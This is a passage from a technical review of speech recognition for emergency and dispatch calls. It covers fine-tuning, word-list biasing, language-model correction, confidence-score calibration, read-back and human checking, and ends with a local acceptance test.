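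Falle (2026), in *Austrian Dialect in ASR*, obtained a much larger gain in a pilot study. She recorded 1,765 clips of simulated emergency medical speech, mostly in the dialect of Carinthia in southern Austria, and fine-tuned two recognisers, Parakeet and Whisper. Parakeet's WER fell from 30.1% to 6.5%, and to 4.7% when she added synthetic medical speech. Whisper's accuracy on the dialect hardly changed.

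The synthetic speech was in standard German, so Parakeet can't have learned the dialect from it. Falle thinks it mainly exposed the model to more medical vocabulary. She fine-tuned each model with a different method, so the comparison doesn't show that Parakeet is inherently easier to adapt.

The most useful figure for an ambulance service is the share of transcripts with serious errors. With the best version of Parakeet, 9.4% of the transcripts still had medical errors and another 3.0% had massive ones, so about one in eight had a serious problem even though the WER was below 5%. The poster doesn't say whether the test speakers also appeared in the training recordings. If they did, the gain would look larger than it would be for new callers.

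### Synthetic emotional speech

Recordings of people in real distress are rare and confidential, so developers have tried generating distressed speech instead. Wu and Lee fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on the emotional sentences from their three speech synthesisers, then tested it on real voices from two sets of podcast clips and a set of laboratory conversations.

Training on all the synthetic speech mostly made recognition worse. On one podcast set and on the conversations, it raised WER with every synthesiser, in the worst case from 15.8% to 22.7%. Synthesisers sometimes skip or repeat words, so some clips don't match the transcripts the recogniser learns from.

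Wu and Lee therefore filtered the clips. They kept those with strong emotion, as rated by another model, on which the recogniser confused more words than in the original human reading but did not miss or add more. With the best of the three synthesisers, the results were:

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts, first set | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| Podcasts, second set | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Laboratory conversations | 9.3% | 8.7% |

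The gains were largest for the most emotional clips, which is what a centre would want. But they were small, and the choice of synthesiser matters a lot, because the same filter made results much worse with a different synthesiser. Accuracy on calm audiobook speech fell very slightly. The test included no phone audio or key terms, and synthetic anger differs from the speech of a caller who is sobbing or shouting over a fire alarm.

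### Street names and expected words

A general recogniser may not have been trained on street names that a local dispatcher would know, such as San Francisco's Arguello Boulevard. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) recorded 78 people saying "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco boulevards and ran the recordings through 15 recognisers. On average, the recognisers got 44% of the street names wrong, even though the researchers accepted any spelling that sounded right. The largest Whisper model had an overall WER of 14% but got 27% of the streets wrong.

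With Whisper base, the street in the transcript was on average 1.3 miles' drive from the right one for people whose main language was English, and 2.4 miles for people with another main language.

The simplest remedy is to describe the expected speech in a written instruction, which some recognisers accept. Stating that the speaker was about to give an address made almost no difference. Listing all 29 street names raised average accuracy only to 76%, and that is a best case, since a real county has thousands of streets, many of which sound alike. Because the correct name was always on the list, the remaining errors suggest that the recognisers misheard names or confused similar-sounding ones.

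Other services accept a list of phrases and increase the score of any candidate that is on it. An early example is *CMU GetGoing* (2019), a phone system for planning trips, whose developers supplied every street intersection in Pittsburgh. The method amounts to changing the second factor in Bayes' rule, and it can go too far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sound fits "Hill Street" four times as well as "Mill Street", but only Mill Street is on the list and the list multiplies its score by ten. The odds are then

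$$10\times\frac{1}{4}=2.5$$

to 1 for the wrong street. Engineers call this over-biasing. Long lists make it more likely, because nearly all the names on them are irrelevant to any given sentence. *Enhancing the Robustness of Contextual ASR to Varying Biasing Information Volumes* (2025) tests for it with a list of 414 personal names, few of which occur in the speech. For an emergency centre, over-biasing has an unpleasant form, since the wrong answer will always be a real local street.

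Hints can also have very little effect. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, transcribed 10.6 hours of old cassette interviews from Alaska with and without written background, which included names, a short biography and 34 local terms. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, the background changed WER by a median of 0.6 points for the worse, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.0. Results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were too unstable to interpret. Running the same recording twice changed the results by more than the background did.

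The listed phrases themselves did improve slightly, but there were too few of them to affect WER. If listed terms make up 2% of all words and their error rate falls from 40% to 20%, overall WER falls by only

$$0.02\times 20=0.4\ \text{points}$$

A centre could therefore transcribe many more street names correctly with no change in WER, which is a good reason to score the names separately. Gemini improved on the listed phrases but made more errors on other words. Cochran and colleagues also cite an earlier air-traffic test in which written hints roughly halved Whisper's error rate, so hints may work better where speakers keep to a small, fixed vocabulary.

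Zhou and colleagues got better results by training models on the street names. They cloned the voices of people speaking Spanish and other languages, synthesised sentences in those languages that included a San Francisco street name, and extracted the name as a clip spoken in a foreign accent. Training on fewer than 1,000 of these clips improved street-name transcription by nearly 60%, relative to the unmodified models, for speakers whose main language wasn't only English. This is the best result in this group because the study measured a key term directly and the training helped the people with the most transcription errors. However, the participants recorded themselves online, and a centre would have to repeat the process whenever it adds streets.

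### Correcting the transcript with a language model

A language model can also correct the text after recognition. It has no access to the sound, so it can only estimate which words are likely. This works well when an error produces nonsense. Given "You sport less time" in a conversation about football, a good model might well recover "You support Leicester", but a reader would have noticed that mistake anyway. The errors that most worried the York linguists, such as "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that", are fluent, so nothing in the wording suggests a mistake. Correction may therefore remove the obvious errors but leave the ones that readers are unlikely to notice.

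Correcting the transcript with a language model does help when there are few possible answers. For *SW-ASR*, Sharma, Naik and Buvaneshwari G (2026) recorded 30 known words ten times each over real mobile calls. A combination of Whisper and another recogniser, Vosk, got only 11% right. They then gave a language model the transcript and the list of words and asked it to choose from the list.

| Method | Words right on mobile calls |
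|---|---|
| Recognisers alone | 11% |
| Language model with the word list | 35% |
| Language model with the list and surrounding context | 51% |

This is one of the few tests on real phone audio, and it scores exactly the words that matter, but it probably overstates how well the method works. In an example from the paper, the context for the word "cat" is a sentence about owning a dog and a cat, which contains the answer. A caller who shouts a single word gives no such context. The model also has to pick a word from the list, so it will replace any word that isn't on the list with one that is.

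Sharma and colleagues had such systems in mind for emergencies. They describe a helpline that used speech recognition to look for words like "help" and "fire". It received over 130,000 calls, of which fewer than 0.03% (under 40) were genuine and the rest were pranks and pocket calls. The paper's accuracy figures come from the 30 recorded words, so they don't measure how many of the genuine calls the filter would have caught.

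Reconstructing whole sentences is much riskier. *Efficient VoIP Communications through LLM-based Real-Time Speech Reconstruction and Call Prioritization* (Venkateshperumal, Rafi and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for emergency calls with lost packets or panicked callers. The system transcribes the call, retrieves similar past calls and asks GPT-3.5, an older language model, what the speaker is most likely saying.

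In one example, the transcript reads "back pain help ambulance not moving". In the model's version, a caller with back pain is calling about another person who isn't moving, so one patient has apparently become two. In another example, a garbled transcript about a gun in a school becomes "There is someone with a gun at the school, I heard gunshots." The transcript contains "gun short", which may be a misheard "gunshot", so the guess could be right. But a dispatcher who reads only the model's sentence can't tell that the gunshots are a guess, and armed police would respond very differently to shots than to a report of a gun.

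The evaluation doesn't detect such additions. Venkateshperumal and colleagues compared the output with reference texts for 19 test cases and treated a poor word-for-word match as desirable, reasoning that the model was adding useful context, so an invented detail counts in the system's favour. They also report that the system captured the right general meaning in every case. A separate part of the system rates urgency. It recognised five of the eight severe cases and rated the other three as moderate.

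### Evidence and costs by remedy

| Remedy | Best evidence | Real phone calls? | Key terms scored? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wideband calls | About 7% fewer errors | No, simulated codecs | No | Every link must support it, and old lines gain nothing |
| Training on noise and echo | 0.1 points better on noisy Turkish speech | No | No | Still worse than the unmodified model |
| Mixing 8 and 16 kHz training audio | 2.9 points better than a small wideband set alone | No, simulated codecs | No | No better than narrowband throughout |
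| Rebuilding high frequencies | WER from 6.1% to 3.9% on an old recogniser | No | No | A doubtful consonant can become a clear wrong one |
| Removing noise | Worse in all 40 combinations tested | No | No | Removes speech along with noise |
| Fine-tuning | Error rate almost halved on police radio | Norwegian emergency calls, with a gain too small to be certain | Partly | Can get worse on other kinds of speech and other languages |
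| Synthetic emotional speech | 0.2 to 0.6 points better after filtering | No | No | Unfiltered speech often raises WER |
| Lists of expected words | 76% of street names right with all 29 names listed | No | Yes | Can replace an unlisted street with a listed one |
| Training on synthetic street names | Nearly 60% better for speakers with another main language | No | Yes | Needs repeating for new names |
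| Choosing from a word list with a language model | From 11% to 51% of single words right | Yes, 300 recordings | Yes | Forces unknown words onto the list |
| Reconstructing sentences | 19 test cases, with no penalty for added details | Test calls only | No | Fluent statements the caller may never have made |

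## Tests of confirmation, confidence scores and human review

A recogniser will get some house numbers wrong however well a centre tunes it. The centre can limit the harm by catching those errors before anyone acts on them. The easiest way is to pick out doubtful words by their confidence scores, which most recognisers already produce. Confirmation and human review take up the time of callers or staff.

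### Where a confidence score comes from

Whisper writes its text in pieces, each a short word or part of a longer one, which it picks from a list of about 52,000. At every step it gives each piece *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ and turns the raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model's confidence in each piece of a word is the probability it assigns to that piece. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) got the best results when they used the lowest of these probabilities as the score for the whole word. For example, if the model writes "Arguello" in three pieces with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 95% (invented figures), its confidence in the word is 50%.

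The confidence score depends partly on how likely the recogniser rates a phrase regardless of the audio. In the earlier example with the kitchen television, "he is now breathing" scored 2.5 times as high as "he is not breathing". That gives a confidence of 2.5/3.5, or 71%, in "now", the word that reverses the meaning.

A word missing from the transcript has no confidence score. If lost packets turn "he is not breathing" into "he is breathing", all three remaining words may score highly. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) excluded 7,489 missing words from its analysis for this reason.

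### Calibration and noise

A recogniser is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the words with a score of 80% are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts all *N* pieces into bins by score and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

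Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, mixed 400 sentences with noise at 29 levels and ran them through an English version of Whisper. The noise had the frequencies and rhythm of speech but contained no words. The table shows the ECE in percentage points and the share of all pieces that were wrong despite a confidence of at least 70%. The "after" columns show the results with the researchers' correction.

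| SNR | ECE before | ECE after | Wrong with a high score, before | Wrong with a high score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 3.8 | 7.6 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 5.7 | 5.2 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 11.2 | 6.1 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 24.0 | 13.5 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

WER rose steeply below 0 dB, but the confidence scores stayed calibrated until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB, so in moderate noise they fell along with accuracy. In the worst noise, more than a fifth of all pieces were wrong but had high scores. The caller who put her phone on the kitchen floor had an SNR of about −5 dB, roughly where the scores start to become unreliable.

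The correction uses temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number *T* greater than 1. If two candidates have raw scores of 3 and 1, the confidence in the first is 88%. With *T* = 2 it drops to 73%, but the recogniser still writes the same word. A small program decides which pieces to correct. The correction helped a lot in the worst noise, but it doubled the ECE between −5 and 0 dB, where the scores had been fine.

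Phone calls could well be harder. Huo and colleagues used 16 kHz audio without a codec, and they removed obvious hallucinations before measuring anything.

### Telling right words from wrong ones

Good calibration isn't enough to find errors. A recogniser that gave every word a score of 95%, and was right 95% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't show which words were wrong. Whisper's scores in the noise experiment separated right pieces from wrong ones, but not sharply. Even in light noise, a threshold that let through a quarter of the wrong pieces also rejected a quarter of the right ones.

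Kuhn and colleagues tested nine recognisers, including Whisper and products from Amazon, Google and Deepgram, on 90 three-minute English recordings. For each transcript, they used hindsight to choose the best confidence threshold for flagging likely errors, which no live service can do. Flagging still caught only 36 to 64% of the wrong words, depending on the product, and only 41 to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. The best threshold averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, so a company that changes supplier can't keep its old setting.

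A separate program can give more reliable confidence scores than the recogniser itself. Aggarwal and colleagues took a copy of Whisper and replaced its last layer, so that it reads a finished transcript alongside the audio and scores each word instead of writing text. On clear audiobooks, a randomly chosen right word outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time, up from 78% with Whisper's own probabilities. On a noisy set of conversations, the figure rose from 69% to 90%. The program's scores were also better than those another company supplied with its own recogniser, though none of the test recordings were phone calls. The best version is as large as the biggest Whisper model, so it adds cost and delay.

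### The Indiana radio study

The best-known test of confidence scores on emergency audio is *Utilizing Emergency Management Audio Messages for Traffic Incident Management Performance Measures* (Gartner, Vajpayee and colleagues, 2026), which used dispatch radio from Indiana. The researchers recorded more than 100,000 transmissions in May and June 2025 along 71 miles of a mostly rural motorway. Whisper transcribed them, and a program searched the text for words such as "I-65" and "crash" and emailed traffic managers when it found them. To measure word error rate (WER), people transcribed 2,907 recordings by hand.

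Whisper turbo's average word error rate was 71.7% over all messages but 33.2% on those longer than 20 words. Its confidence scores also varied less on long messages. Short messages fell into two groups, clear phrases such as "10-4" that scored high and bursts of static that scored low. Gartner and colleagues conclude that confidence scores work as an automatic quality check.

That conclusion goes too far. They compared both WER and confidence with message length, but they don't report a comparison of confidence with WER. Both could improve with length even if confidence didn't predict accuracy among messages of the same length. They could have tested this directly with the 2,907 hand-made transcripts. They do show that a low score helps to filter out static, which is much easier than spotting a wrong mile marker.

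Confidence scores in the study varied by site. The median was 46% at Gary, near Chicago, and 51 to 52% at the other two sites. Discarding messages scoring below 46% would remove half of Gary's messages but fewer at the other sites, so each site needs its own threshold.

The alerts took 59 seconds on average, fast enough for managing a traffic jam. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Public Safety Radio Communications for Interstate Incident Detection* (2025), an earlier article on the same system, describes it as ready for use. The 2026 report is more cautious and calls for a test of how many important broadcasts the system misses before wide deployment.

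No public test appears to measure the calibration of a current recogniser's confidence scores on real emergency or customer-service calls. Calibration may well be poor, since Kuhn and colleagues cite research in which scores became less reliable as accuracy fell. A centre with transcripts of its own calls could check this in an afternoon by grouping the recognised words by score and counting how many in each group are right.

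### What flagging achieves over 10,000 calls

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service takes 10,000 calls and that 5% of the transcripts, or 500, contain a serious error. It flags the 1,000 calls with the lowest confidence, and these include 60% of the errors, or 300. That leaves

$$\frac{500-300}{10{,}000-1{,}000}=\frac{200}{9{,}000}\approx 2.2\%$$

of the accepted calls with a serious error. The rate has more than halved, at the price of 700 flags on calls that were fine.

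If the recogniser is often wrong with a high score, fewer of the errors are among the flagged calls:

| Share of errors in the flagged tenth | Errors flagged | Errors among the 9,000 accepted calls | Error rate in accepted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 200 | 2.2% |
| 30% | 150 | 350 | 3.9% |
| 10%, as with random flags | 50 | 450 | 5.0% |

The service flags 1,000 calls in every row, so its staff would notice little difference between the rows. They could tell them apart only by checking a sample of the calls that the system accepted, which is the work that flagging is supposed to save.

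Flagging a call also doesn't correct its errors. If whoever handles the flagged calls fixes only half of the 300 errors, 350 of the 10,000 calls still end with a serious error, compared with 200 if all 300 are fixed.

### Reading the value back

The obvious way to check a doubtful address is to repeat it to the caller. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) tested this practice, borrowed from aviation, in calls between people in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*. When hospital laboratories phoned urgent results, the recipient repeated them. In 822 calls, this revealed 29 errors (3.5%) and took 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error found. The count doesn't include errors that both sides missed.

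Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, tested machine read-back. They had 48 people record short sentences, which Google's recogniser transcribed with a word error rate of 15%. A synthetic voice then read each transcript aloud once, and the speakers said whether it matched their sentence.

| How the voice read the transcript | Correct judgements | Time to listen and answer |
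|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 s |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 s |
| Slow only when confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 s |
| Normal, after a beep when confidence was low | 79% | 5.4 s |

Slowing the read-back only for doubtful transcripts was significantly better than always reading slowly, but its advantage over normal speed could be due to chance. When participants had to point out the errors, they found 62% of the missing words, 49% of the wrong words and only 2% of the added words. A read-back therefore looks like a poor way to catch hallucinated words. Yet 94% of participants said that errors were easy to identify at normal speed.

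Callers would probably do better with their own address than these people did with random sentences from Twitter. But they would hear the voice over a narrowband line, where "fourteen" and "forty" are easy to confuse unless the digits are read separately ("one, four"). A spoken read-back also can't reveal that the system has written "Stephen" for "Steven", so names need to be spelled out.

When a voice agent asks a caller to confirm a value, it also has to recognise the answer. If it misses or mishears a "no", it can treat a wrong value as confirmed. The agents that Ray and Barres tested could ask callers to confirm or spell a value, but they still often stored the wrong one.

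In the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial, dispatchers took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, so an extra 12.8 seconds would lengthen that by an eighth. It makes sense to use those seconds to confirm the address, because an ambulance sent to the wrong house loses minutes. A centre can also send the crew out on the first version of the address and confirm it while they are getting into the vehicle.

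### Keypads, second recognisers and transfers

Keypad entry avoids speech recognition. Each key sends a pair of tones between about 700 and 1,500 Hz, well within the phone band, though internet calls usually send the key press as data instead. Keypads suit account numbers and dates of birth, which cause many failed identity checks. Assuming half a second per key, a ten-digit number takes five seconds to enter. None of the studies here measured the improvement, but callers' typing mistakes are probably the main remaining source of error. Keypads are impractical for email addresses and for callers whose hands are occupied, such as those doing chest compressions.

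Card numbers can be checked with even less effort. The last digit is computed from the others, so the check fails if a single digit is wrong, and the agent can ask for the number again without bothering callers whose number was recognized correctly.

Running a second recogniser on the same audio costs the caller almost no time, because the two can work in parallel. The service accepts a value if they agree and asks again if they don't. If each gets 5% of addresses wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong in

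$$0.05^2=0.25\%$$

of cases. But both receive the same blurred "s" from the same line. If half of one system's errors fall on addresses that the other also gets wrong, the figure is 2.5%, and whenever the two make the same mistake, the check finds nothing.

Sharma and colleagues used confidence scores to choose between two recognisers instead of comparing their answers. Their system used Whisper's answer if its score was at least as high as Vosk's and above a set threshold, and otherwise used Vosk's. It got 49% of single words right on clean recordings and 11% on mobile calls. They don't report results for either recogniser alone, so the gain from combining them is unknown. The rule also treats a score of 0.8 from Whisper as equivalent to 0.8 from Vosk, which is valid only if both are calibrated on that kind of audio.

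Transferring the caller to a person is the most reliable remedy when the recogniser fails every time because of the caller's accent or phone line. It is also the most expensive. If a member of staff spends two minutes on each of the 1,000 flagged calls in the invented example, the work takes 33 hours, or nearly seven minutes for each of the 300 errors. The caller may also have to wait in a queue, so an emergency line would need someone free to take the call at once.

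### People who check transcripts

Researchers were once more hopeful about human checking. *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?* (Endo, Ward and Terada, 2002) proposed an editor that highlights suspect words and lets the user jump from one to the next. Simple experiments in the paper suggested that the editor could be valuable.

Kuhn and colleagues tested highlighting with current technology. They asked 36 native German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts with a WER of about 6% while the recording played once without a pause. Participants removed 47% of the errors without highlighting, 48% with about 4% of the words highlighted, and 45% with 13 to 21% highlighted, so the highlighting made no measurable difference. With few highlights, they were more likely to change a highlighted word than others, but this didn't improve the transcript overall. Ten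 participants commented that the feature was irritating, and seven that they ended up ignoring it.

The participants were students and researchers who had no other task and were listening to fairly clear speech, yet they left about half of the errors uncorrected. A dispatcher also has to question the caller, fill in a form and decide what to send. Nobody seems to have measured how many transcript errors dispatchers catch during this work, but they are unlikely to catch a larger share.

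Checking a transcript is even harder for a reviewer who has only the text. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley found that 32.4% of the wrong words in their Bradford and Leicester transcripts changed the meaning but still made sense in context. This is a good reason to link every line of text to its audio.

Nowrin and Vertanen write that one reason listeners miss errors is that most transcripts are right, so people get used to accepting them.

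### The dispatcher who hears the caller

A dispatcher on the line doesn't depend on the transcript, because she hears the caller directly, knows the local streets and can ask again. If she mishears 2% of addresses, the recogniser gets 10% wrong, and their errors are independent, both would get only 0.2% wrong. She also doesn't have to correct the transcript, since an incorrect "fourteen" does no harm if she has already typed "forty".

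That protection weakens if the dispatcher reads the address off the screen whenever the line is bad, because the recogniser is also most likely to be wrong on those calls. Pre-filled forms encourage dispatchers to rely on the screen, since confirming an address that is already there takes less thought than typing one. Motorola Solutions, for example, advertises software that prepares incidents from transcribed radio traffic for a dispatcher to confirm. A centre could keep the two sources separate by having the dispatcher enter the address first and then showing the machine's version only if it differs.

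A dispatcher's check of the transcript offers no protection if others receive the text first. Government Technology describes a police department where a live transcript delivered information before anyone had entered the incident in the dispatch system. The head start can be valuable, but officers who set off at that point are relying on the speech recogniser alone. Software prompts like those in Seattle are also based on the machine's analysis of the call, regardless of what the dispatcher has heard.

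### A local acceptance test

Thresholds, error rates and even the ranking of products vary between settings, so a centre has to test a recogniser on its own calls before relying on it. The calls should come from its own recording system, with the usual codecs and artefacts. A random sample shows the overall error rate, but it will contain few whispered calls, bad lines or speakers of minority languages, so the centre should add more of each and report their results separately. The test should also include stretches of silence and hold music.

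Two people should transcribe each call from scratch instead of correcting a machine's draft. They should agree in advance on a list of key terms that includes addresses, numbers, symptoms, drugs and the word "not". The centre then counts missing, wrong and invented key terms for each group of callers and each noise level.

Small groups give rough answers. If 10% of 150 calls from one group have a key-term error, the 95% margin is

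$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{150}}\approx 4.8\ \text{points}$$

either way, and halving it takes four times as many calls. A centre that finds 10% in one group and 14% in another therefore can't yet say that the recogniser treats them differently, though it has good reason to collect more.

If the centre plans to flag calls by confidence, it should choose the threshold using half of the calls and measure how many errors get through on the other half. It should also test dispatchers by having them handle replayed calls at a realistic pace with transcripts on screen, some of which contain known errors. It should judge the results by the address or priority the dispatchers enter and how long they take.

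The whole test has to run again after each model update, which a cloud supplier may install without being asked. Using the same calls makes the comparison much sharper, because only the calls whose result changed matter. If an update fixes *b* calls and breaks *c*, the difference is probably real when

$$\frac{|b-c|}{\sqrt{b+c}}>1.96$$

If an update fixes 30 results and breaks 12, the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum is 2.8, so the new version is better. If it fixes 30 and breaks 22, the ratio is 1.1, which could be chance. Some products return a different transcript each time they receive the same audio, so the centre should first run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update. It should also withhold the test calls from the supplier, since a model trained on them would pass without being any better on new calls.
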